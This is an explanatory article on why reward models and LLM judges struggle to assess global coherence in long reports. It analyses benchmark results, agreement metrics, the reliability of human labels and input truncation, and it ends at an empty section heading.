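# Limits of reward models and LLM judges on very long documents

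## What is being judged, and how a score is produced

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score, compare or rank texts. A reward model does similar work, but developers train it specifically for this, using pairs of texts in which the better one is labeled. They then use its scores to train another model or to pick the best of several outputs. Both exist largely because human assessment is slow and expensive, especially for long texts. Developers now apply them to research reports, literature surveys, essays and fiction, some of which run to tens of thousands of words.

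It is hard to know what such a score measures. It might reflect properties of the whole document, such as whether the conclusion follows from evidence forty pages earlier, or it might mainly reflect the quality of individual passages. The two usually go together because people who write muddled paragraphs also tend to write muddled arguments, so a judge that responds only to the quality of passages can look reliable for a long time.

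### Tokens and the context window

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In English, a token is about three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so a 9,000-word report is roughly 12,000 tokens. The count varies with the model's encoding, so lengths reported in different papers are only roughly comparable.

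The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. A judge's window has to hold the instructions, the document, any scoring guide or source material, and the judge's own response (Anthropic, *Context windows*). *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth of windows from 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million for Claude Opus 5.5, and a 12,000-token report takes up about 1.2 per cent of that. The largest current models therefore rarely lack room for a single report, though they may not use everything in the window.

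### A report that reads well and contradicts itself

Suppose a city council commissions a 9,000-word report on a congestion charge, divided into nine sections of equal length. Section 2 reviews the traffic forecasts. It rejects a consultant's estimate that traffic will fall by 30 per cent, because the underlying survey covered only summer weekdays, and settles on 12 per cent. Section 7 then uses the 30 per cent figure to calculate how many extra buses the city needs. The arithmetic in section 7 is correct and every paragraph in the report reads well, but the council orders far too many buses as a result of using the wrong figure.

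This report has local coherence, the fit between a sentence or paragraph and the text immediately around it, but lacks global coherence, the fit of all parts into one consistent and ordered whole. Research on reading has long made this distinction. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) explains it through memory. Readers achieve local coherence by connecting a new sentence to what is still in short-term memory, and global coherence by connecting it to earlier information that is no longer active. Mary's cheeseburger order can follow smoothly from the sentence before it and still contradict a much earlier statement that she is a vegetarian.

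Two components of global coherence matter especially in reports. Cross-section consistency means that claims in different sections do not contradict each other, and the 30 per cent figure violates it. Argumentative progression means that later steps of an argument depend on and advance earlier ones. The congestion report fails here too, because its bus calculation should build on the forecast from section 2. A document can be consistent without this progression. If section 7 took its bus numbers from a national rule of thumb and ignored the forecasts, the sections would not contradict each other, but the argument would make no use of section 2.

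Researchers define global coherence differently, which affects what a test can show. *BBScore* (2023) defines it as the degree to which the components of a text maintain a cohesive representation of the main topic. The congestion report meets that standard because it never strays from congestion charging. *Entropy and Graph Based Modelling of Document Coherence using Discourse Entities* (2015) ties global coherence to relations between distant parts of a text, which is closer to what went wrong in the report. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) gives the broadest account of the three, counting contradiction and causal inconsistency as failures alongside topical disconnection. A metric for global coherence can therefore detect drift from the topic and still miss the problem with the buses.

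### From a document to one number

A scalar reward model outputs a single number through a layer added to a language model. The underlying model turns each token into a vector, its hidden state, and revises that vector layer by layer, drawing on the tokens that came before. After the last layer the reward model takes the vector at the final token and computes

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}} + b$$

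Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the document, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}$ is the final token's hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ is a learned weight vector of the same length, and $b$ is a learned constant. The formula comes from *CRISP* (2026), which describes reward models for culturally appropriate answers, but the design is standard. Both training and scoring usually discard the outputs at every token but the last (*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, 2026).

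Anything the model has computed about sections 2 and 7 therefore affects the score only if it reaches that last vector. The final token can draw on every earlier one, but this doesn't guarantee that the information gets there. In short stories, de Langis and colleagues found contradictions much harder to recover from the hidden state at the last token than from the one at the contradictory sentence.

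The weights come from training on preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject, derives the usual method from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

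$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss for one training pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct preference:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

with $r_w$ the score of the preferred text (the winner) and $r_l$ the score of the rejected one (the loser). If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the winner leads by 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over many pairs.

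The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so a reward of 7.3 has meaning only when compared with another score.

For long documents, it matters more that the label applies to the pair as a whole and doesn't show where or why the losing document went wrong. If the preferred documents in the training set also tend to have better sentences, a model can greatly reduce the loss by scoring sentences. Headings, connectives and fluent phrasing are local cues, meaning features visible within a short passage that can change a score without any grasp of the whole. Training reinforces reliance on these cues whenever they predict the label. Training pushes a model to detect rejected figures that reappear five sections later only if the data contain pairs in which that error decides the outcome. Training texts are often too short to contain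 such errors. The *CRISP* models, for example, train on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, about a sixth of the length of the congestion report.

A process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning, given all the steps before it. A version for reports could in principle give a weak section its own low score. It would need training labels for every section and a rule, such as taking the mean or the minimum, for combining the section scores into one.

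### Judges that write their verdict

LLM judges and generative reward models both produce their verdicts as text, often with an explanation. Developers train generative reward models specifically to judge. Both take instructions and one or more documents as input, sometimes with a rubric (a list of criteria) or a reference answer.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces the influential judge prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. The prompt instructs the judge to compare two answers, explain its reasoning briefly, and then choose the first, the second or a tie, without regard to the answers' order or length. Its six criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Consistency between parts of an answer is not listed, though a judge could consider it under accuracy. The omission hardly matters for a reply of a few paragraphs,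 but in a 9,000-word report, inconsistency is the fault that would cost the council money.

Unlike a scalar reward model, a generative reward model can write an explanation, and it can draw on any passage in its context window as it writes. It could point out that section 7 of a document uses a figure rejected in section 2. It could also write a paragraph praising the clear structure and award nine out of ten. Even a sensible explanation doesn't establish what led to the verdict. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that some generative reward models gave explanations that contradicted their own verdicts when judging answers against long source texts.

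### Forms of verdict and measures of agreement

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one document at a time. In pairwise judging, it picks the better of two, and in listwise judging, it ranks several at once. Pointwise judging needs the shortest prompts but produces ties. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that generative models often gave different responses identical scores. Pairwise verdicts can change when the two documents swap places in the prompt (a candidate-order effect), so *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Listwise prompts get long quickly. The scientific surveys in that study average 28,758 tokens, so four of them take up about 115,000 tokens before any instructions.

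Meta-evaluation tests a judge against trusted reference verdicts, ideally from human experts. The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which judge and reference prefer the same document. Scores and rankings convert easily into pairs, so the measure works for them too. Guessing gives 50 per cent when there are no ties. Chen and colleagues count a tie as correct only if the reference also has one, and they count outright failures, such as a prompt too long for the window, as errors. A judge can therefore score below 50 per cent on their test without tending to prefer the document that the reference ranks lower.

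The accuracy expected from random guessing varies widely between tasks. It is 25 per cent for picking the preferred response out of four, as in most of *Long-form RewardBench*, 16.7 per cent for fully ranking three responses, and 4.2 per cent for fully ranking four. An accuracy of 40 per cent is therefore far above chance for a full ranking of four responses, but below the 50 per cent expected by chance when choosing between two.

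For rankings, researchers often report Kendall's tau. Count the pairs that judge and reference put in the same order ($C$, concordant) and those they put in opposite order ($D$, discordant). Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Four reports make six pairs. If the judge agrees with the experts on five and disagrees on one, tau is 4/6, or 0.67, and pairwise accuracy is 83 per cent. Identical rankings give a tau of 1, reversed rankings −1, and random rankings 0 on average. Without ties, tau equals twice the accuracy minus one, so even a tau of 0.3 means that the judge and the experts agree on 65 per cent of pairs. Chen and colleagues use tau-b, which allows for ties by changing the denominator to $\sqrt{(C+D+T_1)(C+D+T_2)}$, where $T_1$ counts pairs tied only in the judge's scores and $T_2$ counts pairs tied only in the reference.

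None of these figures shows why a judge agreed. If experts prefer one report because its argument holds together, and it also has the better prose, a judge that responds only to prose will still agree with them on that pair. Telling whether a judge responds to the argument or the prose takes a different kind of test, such as comparing two copies of the congestion report that differ only in the figure in section 7.

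### Two meanings of "long"

Papers on "long" judging study either long responses or long source texts, sometimes under almost the same name. In *Long-form RewardBench*, by Huang and colleagues, the judge evaluates long responses. In *Long-RewardBench*, by Tang and colleagues, the judge is given a question and a source text of up to 128,000 tokens and must decide which of several answers is better, though the answers themselves may be short. Liu and colleagues also distinguish long-context comprehension from long-form generation, and Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output* that research has concentrated on comprehension.

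Results from tests on long sources apply only in part to grading long reports. A model that cannot find the relevant passage in a long source will probably also have trouble finding section 2 of a report while it processes section 7. But a question about a source specifies what to look for, while a request to grade the congestion report doesn't identify the traffic figure as something to check. A report with 200 factual claims contains 19,900 pairs of claims that might conflict.

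The best-known tests of judges cover neither situation. Chen and colleagues tabulated the lengths of the judged texts in existing benchmarks, then built LongJudgeBench, which uses longer texts. The table below compares some of their figures with those of Huang and colleagues, who counted tokens slightly differently.

| Benchmark | Mean length of judged text (tokens) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 106 | 49 |
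| MT-Bench | 194 | 142 |
| RewardBench | 195 | 115 |
| RewardBench 2 | 312 | 265 |
| JudgeBench | 446 | 387 |
| Long-form RewardBench | 3,208 (preferred), 2,741 (rejected) | not given |
| LongJudgeBench | 9,250 | not given |

Even the benchmarks with "long" in their names include some fairly short texts. Huang and colleagues accepted responses of 200 tokens or more, and half of the creative-writing samples in LongJudgeBench are shorter than about 2,200.

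High accuracy on RewardBench and JudgeBench is evidence about judging texts of a page or less, because the average text is about 146 words long in RewardBench and about 335 in JudgeBench. An answer that short can contradict itself, but the two conflicting claims will be within a few sentences of each other. In the congestion report, four sections separate the two claims. That is about 5,300 tokens, or twelve times the length of the average JudgeBench answer.

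## How far verdicts on long documents agree with human experts

LongJudgeBench tests LLM judges against human verdicts on texts that are mostly about as long as the congestion report or longer. Chen and colleagues put it together from six datasets, with 1,966 texts in all. The people who supplied the reference verdicts assessed different things in each:

- DeepResearch Bench has 200 Chinese research reports, four on each of 50 questions. Three experts scored them for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability.
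- RealDeepResearch, which Chen and colleagues built themselves, has 640 formatted reports in Chinese and English. Two annotators scored each one for logical structure, presentation and bias.
- SurGE has 41 sets of four computer-science surveys, one by human authors and three by machines. Two experts ranked each set for structure and again for content.
- WritingPreferenceBench has 263 pairs of creative texts. Professional evaluators scored them for creativity, style and emotional resonance.
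- MA has 90 comparisons of machine-written medical reviews, which eight graduate students judged on insight.
- VerifyBench has 316 worked solutions. The only question is whether the final answer is right.

The eight judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6, and Qwen3-32B with and without its thinking mode. They date from 2024 to the first half of 2026. Each judged the texts unaided, with a rubric, with reference material (such as a correct answer or an expert's report), and with both a rubric and references. Mean accuracy across the 32 combinations was 56.4 per cent, and only 12 exceeded 60 per cent. Qwen3-Max with references was the most accurate, at 67.4 per cent.

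The table averages the eight judges' accuracy in each setting, in per cent. Creative writing has no reference texts.

| Texts | Median tokens | No aid | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text (DeepResearch Bench) | 9,605 | 54.8 | 70.8 | 62.7 | 70.3 |
| Research reports, formatted (RealDeepResearch) | 9,610 | 41.8 | 47.9 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Surveys, structure (SurGE) | 35,949 | 54.5 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
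| Surveys, content (SurGE) | 35,949 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 53.4 |
| Creative writing (WritingPreferenceBench) | 2,179 | 57.7 | 57.8 | – | – |
| Worked solutions (VerifyBench) | 1,693 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 81.7 | 78.4 |
| Medical reviews (MA) | 4,516 | 51.6 | 47.6 | 50.3 | 49.8 |

### What an accuracy of 56 per cent means

Chen and colleagues call their overall mean only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. That is too harsh on the judges, because 50 per cent is the chance level only where a judge has to name a winner. On the two sets of research reports, the judge scores each report separately, and any tie that the experts don't share counts against it. Suppose a judge ties on a share $t$ of the pairs that the experts separated, and picks the better report in a share $a$ of the rest. Its accuracy on those pairs is

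$$(1-t)\,a$$

With $t = 0.3$ and $a = 0.65$, this gives 45.5 per cent. The judge appears to do worse than random guessing, although it is right 65 per cent of the time when it expresses a preference.

On RealDeepResearch, GPT-4o-mini with a rubric probably also gave many reports the same score. Its accuracy was 34.6 per cent, the fourth lowest of the 32 results, yet its Spearman correlation with the experts was 0.38, the second highest. (Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, like Kendall's tau.) A judge can hardly be among the best at ordering the reports and among the worst at comparing them unless many of its scores are tied, which can easily happen with 16 reports on every topic.

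Other low scores reflect real disagreement with the experts. When GPT-4o-mini ranked the surveys by content using references, its accuracy was 17.1 per cent and its correlation was −0.57, so it tended to reverse the experts' order. Failed calls, including refusals, also lower the figures.

VerifyBench has a different chance level. A judge that always gave the more common label, "correct" or "incorrect", would score that label's share of the solutions. The medical reviews have a sensible chance level but little data. With 90 comparisons, a judge that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent. The 32 results range from 39 to 60 per cent, so there is no good evidence that any of these judges can recognize insight in a medical review.

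Comparing datasets is safer than relying on the overall mean. The research reports in DeepResearch Bench and RealDeepResearch have almost the same median length, but accuracy averaged 64.6 per cent on the former and 44.6 per cent on the latter. Ties may explain part of this gap, but not all of it. With rubrics, the judges' average Spearman correlation was 0.49 on DeepResearch Bench and 0.32 on RealDeepResearch.

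One possible reason is that the human annotators on RealDeepResearch judged logical structure, which covers overall organization, whether a section's content matches its heading, and whether the reasoning holds together. This is closer to global coherence than anything in the DeepResearch Bench criteria. Chen and colleagues also wrote a quarter of the prompts to produce reports that look authoritative but contain hidden logical flaws. However, the two datasets differ in other ways. In RealDeepResearch, four systems answer four versions of each prompt, so many pairs come from the same system and may be close in quality. The result is consistent with judges struggling with properties of the whole document, but it doesn't isolate the effect of those properties.

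### When rubrics and references help

Rubrics raised accuracy by 16 points on DeepResearch Bench and by about 7 on the structure of surveys. They lowered it by nearly 9 points on the content of the same surveys and by 4 on the medical reviews. Part of the benefit probably comes from specifying how the experts weigh depth against readability, which the judge would otherwise have to infer, rather than from better reading. A rubric that matches the experts' standards poorly can therefore lower accuracy.

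References appear to help most, raising the overall mean from 53.3 to 58.7 per cent. Most of this gain comes from VerifyBench, where the reference is the correct answer and accuracy rose from 54.9 to 81.7. On the other five measures with references, average accuracy rose from 52.2 to 54.1. A good report on the same subject helps much less in judging another report than an answer key does in checking the final answer at the end of a long text.

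The gains from rubrics and references did not add up when the judge was given both. On survey structure, the judge scored 61.8 per cent with rubrics alone and 60.9 with references alone, but 48.7 with both, which was lower than with neither. Extended reasoning did not reliably help either. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-32B improved from 38.0 to 46.4 per cent on RealDeepResearch, but its overall average fell from 57.6 to 52.5.

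### Whether length itself is the problem

To test how length affects accuracy, Chen and colleagues took their four strongest judges without aids, sorted the items in each dataset by length, and measured accuracy in each quarter. For pairs, they used the mean length of the two texts. Accuracy fell from the shortest quarter to the longest on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. On DeepResearch Bench it was highest in the second quarter. On creative writing, some judges did better with longer texts. On the medical reviews, accuracy rose with length for some judges and fell for others.

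Even the three declines are weak evidence that length causes errors. In SurGE, for example, each set contains one human survey, which averages 23,419 tokens, and three machine surveys, which average 2,156, 42,429 and 47,028. The shortest comes from a simple system. The pair with the lowest mean length is therefore usually the simple system's survey and the human one, which ought to be easy to judge, while the pair with the highest is usually two elaborate machine surveys. Accuracy would fall from the shorter pairs to the longer ones even if the judges read every token equally well.

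The same gap in length can make a judge seem more accurate than it is. If the experts ranked the very short survey last, a judge that always preferred the longer text would be right on the three pairs that include that survey, out of six in the set.

VerifyBench may have a similar problem, since harder questions tend to need longer solutions. Separating length from difficulty would require testing judges on the same document, with the same fault, at several lengths. The results for the quarters do rule out a simple rule that judges get worse as texts get longer, and the kind of judgment matters at least as much as length.

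### Broad coverage mistaken for an answer

One of the failures that Chen and colleagues describe comes from computational chemistry. A user wanted to simulate an external electric field acting on a single-atom catalyst in the program Gaussian, but didn't know how the molecule was oriented. Because the effect of a field depends on its direction relative to the molecule, a useful answer would have to explain how to choose or vary that direction when the orientation is uncertain.

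The response ran to about 12,000 tokens. It explained Gaussian's syntax for fields at length, then covered another program, VASP, and various general topics. Only a few sentences, perhaps 120 tokens or one per cent of the text, dealt with the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave the response 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

The response's main fault is its proportions, which shows only when the whole text is compared with the question. A reader checking it paragraph by paragraph might find little to object to, and it has plenty of relevant vocabulary, orderly sections and detail for a judge that rewards them. The case fits the idea that judges score local cues, although a single example can't show how common the error is. A gap of 3.4 points also doesn't necessarily count as an error in the accuracy figures. If Qwen3-Max gives nearly every report about nine, it is lenient, but it loses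 accuracy only when it scores this response as high as a better one, or higher.

A second case looks similar, but the judge's error came from a gap in technical knowledge. A user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a communication method that Anthropic had recently released. The response was about 14,000 tokens long and mainly covered an older kind of streaming in a different Anthropic interface. Qwen3-Max confused the two and gave the response 8.85, against a human score of 5.37. It would probably have made the same mistake with a 300-token response, so length doesn't explain every error in judging long documents.

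### Reward models on long responses

Chen and colleagues tested only LLM judges. *Long-form RewardBench*, by Huang and colleagues, covers scalar reward models as well, though its responses average only about 3,000 tokens. In four of its five subsets, the model has to find the preferred response among four. In the fifth, on mathematical reasoning, it chooses between two. Random guessing would score about 32 per cent overall. These are some of the leading results, with GPT-4o for comparison:

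| Model | Type | Overall | Questions | Retrieval | Chat | Writing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B | scalar | 74.9 | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | generative | 74.6 | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | generative | 74.4 | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | scalar | 74.4 | 59.7 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 |
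| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | generative | 73.6 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | generative | 60.9 | 46.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 |

All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. A scalar model with only three billion parameters comes first, ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Huang and colleagues conclude that scalar models do better overall, while generative models are better at checking reasoning, where they can work through the steps before giving a verdict.

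They also conclude that reward models do significantly worse on long responses than on general ones, but their own table only weakly supports this. The 22 models in the published leaderboard average 70.2 on the long responses and 71.8 on RewardBench 2, which has much shorter texts and also relies mainly on picking the best of four. Scores on the original RewardBench are far higher, often over 90, but that test uses pairs, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

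How one asks a generative model matters more than this difference. When GPT-4.1 saw all the candidates together and selected the best, it scored 74.6. When it gave each response its own score, it dropped to 53.1. The gap was wider still for Gemini 2.5 Flash (73.6 against 40.8) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (69.0 against 29.2). Huang and colleagues attribute this to ties. If the scores are 8, 8, 7 and 6, and the preferred response is one of the two eights, the whole item counts as wrong. Scalar models escape the penalty because their scores have many decimal places. (The scoring result for Claude Opus 4 is unusable, because its reported total, 58.9, is lower than all five subset scores that it should average.)

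Models fine-tuned for judging did worst, often because they didn't produce a usable verdict. On the four subsets with four candidates, RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-32B gave invalid output in 46.7 per cent of cases when scoring and 23.3 per cent when selecting. The corresponding rates were 73.9 and 68.8 per cent for Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, and 71.2 and 7.9 per cent for Selene-1-Mini. Huang and colleagues think that these models have overfitted to choosing between two texts. Their low totals are therefore weak evidence of how well they can read a long response.

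### What the labels in these benchmarks represent

Chen and colleagues object that language models produced most of the labels in *Long-form RewardBench*, which makes the test potentially circular. For the items outside the reasoning subset, about 71 per cent of the total, GPT-4o wrote criteria for each instruction and scored the responses against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that the chosen response was better than the other three. The remaining labels depend on whether a mathematical solution is correct.

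GPT-4o helped make the labels but scores only 60.9 overall and 46.5 on general questions, so circularity does not simply favor the model that made them. GPT-4o evidently judges rather differently with a list of tailored criteria than when it is just asked to pick the best response. The more serious objection is that a high score on these subsets means agreement with a procedure run by two language models, and nobody has shown how closely experts would agree with that procedure.

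The items also allow shortcuts. Most of the preferred responses come from large proprietary models and most of the rejected ones from smaller models, and the preferred responses are longer on average. A scalar model could therefore score well by recognizing a stronger writer's style, without following any argument.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) removes one of these shortcuts. It uses pairs and larger groups of research reports whose lengths differ by no more than about 10 per cent, and leaves out groups with large differences in quality. Most reports run to between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. On the 160 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 91.9 per cent and Kimi-K2-Instruct 87.5. The best scalar model scored 68.1, and the small Skywork model that leads Huang and colleagues' table scored 64.4. The scalar models' advantage disappeared, which may be due to the matched lengths, the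 change from general responses to research reports, or both.

Generative models lost much of their advantage when they compared more reports. GPT-4.1 put four reports in exactly the right order in 33.3 per cent of cases. The 70-billion-parameter scalar model in the table above did so in 48.5 per cent, although it had picked the better of two reports in only 66.3 per cent. A scalar model scores each report separately, so adding reports doesn't lengthen its input. There were only 33 groups of four, so each group accounts for about three percentage points.

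These labels also began with language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored the reports with detailed rubrics, and human reviewers who had doctorates or were studying for them discarded cases where they completely disagreed with the scores. This check makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes cases where people and models judge a report differently, which are the cases of most interest here.

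### Studies that report high agreement

Some studies find far better agreement with people. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 as a judge of four writing tasks: filling a gap in a text, revising a draft, expanding an outline and writing from a short instruction. Thirty-six annotators with backgrounds in writing rated nine model outputs for each of 200 instructions. In 88 to 92 per cent of the pairs formed from these ratings, GPT-5.2 preferred the same output as the annotators.

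The same GPT-5.2 averaged between 45 and 53 per cent on LongJudgeBench, depending on the aids it was given. The contrast arises largely because the texts here are short and the judge sees a reference, usually the professional text from which the researchers derived the instruction. The table gives the mean length of these references (in tokens or characters) and the percentage agreement with and without them.

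| Task | Reference length, Chinese | Reference length, English | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap | 422 | 409 | 88 | 72 |
| Revise a draft | 982 | 419 | 90 | 64 |
| Expand an outline | 1,780 | 1,546 | 88 | 64 |
| Write from an instruction | 1,857 | 1,624 | 92 | 56 |

The reference mattered most for the longest texts, which also had the least guidance. Without it, agreement on complete pieces was 56 per cent. GPT-5.2 had similar results on the creative writing in LongJudgeBench, 52.7 per cent without a rubric and 57.2 per cent with one, so the two studies' results are much closer than their headline figures suggest.

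The agreement figures from *RAVEL* are also imprecise. All of them are even numbers, which suggests 50 pairs per task. If so, a result of 56 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 42 to 70 per cent. The nine outputs came from models of very different strength, which probably made many pairs easy to judge. *RAVEL* supports using GPT-5.2 to compare texts of one or a few pages when a professional example is available, but it gives no reason to expect 90 per cent agreement on a 9,000-word report without one.

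Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, provide a more serious counterexample, because their material is research reports and their judge, GPT-5.5, is newer. (It isn't the newest model in the study, which also scores reports written with GPT-6.) They collected human preferences on 80 pairs of reports, and their evaluator matched 69 of them, or 86.3 per cent. Ties had to match, as in LongJudgeBench. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.75:

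$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side chooses each verdict. The published figures imply a $p_e$ of about 0.46, so the evaluator achieved roughly three quarters of the possible improvement over chance. If the pairs are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the raw agreement runs from about 77 to 92 per cent. The lower end is above 74.7 per cent, the best result on research reports in LongJudgeBench.

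But the evaluator involves much more than prompting GPT-5.5. Human reviewers selected and revised an average of 27.5 criteria per task in advance. GPT-5.5 first scores each full report on some of these criteria. It then breaks both reports down into claims, conditions and supporting relations, links each to a passage, and compares the relevant passages on the remaining criteria. Another model can check important claims against outside sources. The system compares each pair of reports in both orders and combines all the results in a statistical model. A judge simply asked for a grade would have to work out what to look for and bring the relevant passages together on its own.

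Wu and colleagues also ran a harder test on 119 controlled revisions, for which people had confirmed whether the quality changed. Their evaluator reached a macro-F1 of 64.2 per cent. Macro-F1 gives the three possible verdicts equal weight, however common each is. Scoring each version separately with the same coverage gave 37.8 per cent. The result suggests that telling two systems' reports apart is easier than judging how a revision changed the quality of one report, although macro-F1 isn't directly comparable with the 86.3 per cent agreement.

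### Newer judges on other tasks

Results for other recent models come from tasks less similar to judging long reports. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries (2026)* compared LLM judges with specialist physicians on answers to clinical questions. The judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. The average correlation was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. Combining several judges by vote didn't help, giving a correlation of −0.07. The answers weren't long documents, so these results show that a recent and generally capable model can be a poor substitute for an expert even when length isn't the difficulty.

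A judge validated on one kind of text may do worse on another. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded (2026)* had models label specific items in humanitarian situation reports. One judge, Luna, agreed well with the human labels on reports by professionals (kappa 0.76), but much less on machine-written reports (0.47). A Gemini judge's kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.73. The sample had only 50 items of each kind, and the human labels came from the researchers. The drop still matters because developers use judges mainly on machine-written text.

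### How reliable the human verdicts are

Experts disagree with each other, so no judge can be expected to reach 100 per cent agreement. On DeepResearch Bench, agreement between the human experts was 68.4 per cent, and the eight LLM judges with rubrics averaged 70.8 per cent agreement with the mean of the experts' scores. This suggests that judges may have little left to gain on this dataset by the usual measure. It doesn't show that they are better than experts, because the mean of three people's scores is steadier than any one person's.

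For RealDeepResearch, Chen and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.76 for the averaged scores. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between documents and not differences between annotators. With two annotators per document, the corresponding figure for one annotator is

$$\frac{0.76}{2 - 0.76} \approx 0.61$$

Some of the judges' apparent errors on close pairs of reports will therefore come from noise in the human labels. The creative-writing set reduces this noise by keeping only pairs on which at least two of three annotators agreed and the scores differed by at least one point. This filter also makes the pairs easier to judge than an unfiltered sample would be.

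Many studies report much less about their human verdicts. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from computational-linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate generated text, including dialogue, summaries and longer forms. Among papers that gave the number of annotators, the median was three. Only 46 per cent of the papers reported how well the annotators agreed, and 9 per cent reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals. None had calculated in advance how many samples it needed. Mei and colleagues counted an item as reported even if a paper mentioned it only briefly, so actual practice is unlikely to be better than these figures suggest.

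Even a sound measure of overall agreement can hide which cases go wrong. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared human raters with 17 small open models on summaries of news articles in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. They estimated each summary's quality and each rater's strictness, then measured how far the actual ratings strayed from what those estimates predicted. The estimates of quality from the three expert raters and the larger models correlated at 0.69, but the two groups' estimates of which cases were hard to rate correlated at only 0.09.

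Cong and colleagues measured how predictable ratings were within each group of raters, human and model. The models' ratings were least predictable on consistency, meaning whether a summary is faithful to its article. People's ratings were least predictable on coherence, where the models' ratings were unusually predictable. This doesn't show that coherence is easy for LLM judges to assess, because 17 models that all mistook smooth transitions for coherence would also produce very predictable ratings.

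## Text and evidence the judge never receives

Judges and experts sometimes disagree because they worked from different material. Software may have shortened the document before the judge received it, or the judge may have received the whole document but not the source containing the evidence of a flaw. A more capable judge doesn't solve either problem. Let $T(d)$ be the input the judge receives for document $d$. If two documents produce the same input, so that $T(d_1) = T(d_2)$, no judge can reliably prefer the better one.

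### How truncation works

Truncation means cutting a text to a length limit before the model reads it. Developers set one limit in training, the longest sequence the model learns from, and whoever runs the model later sets another in the code that prepares the input. If the second limit is lower, the model never receives text that it could have handled. If it is higher, the model may score documents longer than any it has learned from, and users can't tell this from the score.

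The cut usually happens in the tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens. With truncation switched on, the tokenizer discards every token beyond the limit and passes the rest to the model, which returns a score as usual. This causes no error, so a program that scores thousands of reports can shorten most of them without anyone noticing.

The tokenizer can cut an overlong input from either end. Cutting from the left removes the beginning, which normally includes the user's request, so the model may score a report without the question it was supposed to answer. Cutting from the right removes the ending, which is an extra problem for scalar reward models because they compute the score from the hidden state at the last token. In training, that token usually comes at the end of a complete response. After a cut, it may fall in the middle of a sentence, so the score may be unreliable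 even for the text that remains.

If the limit is 4,096 tokens, the model receives 34 per cent of the 12,000-token report on the congestion charge, ignoring the space taken by the request. Cutting from the right leaves sections 1 to 3 and a few lines of section 4, which include the passage that rejects the 30 per cent estimate but not the bus calculation that uses it. Cutting from the left leaves sections 7 to 9, which include the calculation but not the rejection. No stretch of 4,096 tokens contains both, because the four sections that separate them take up about 5,300 tokens.

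### The limits of actual reward models

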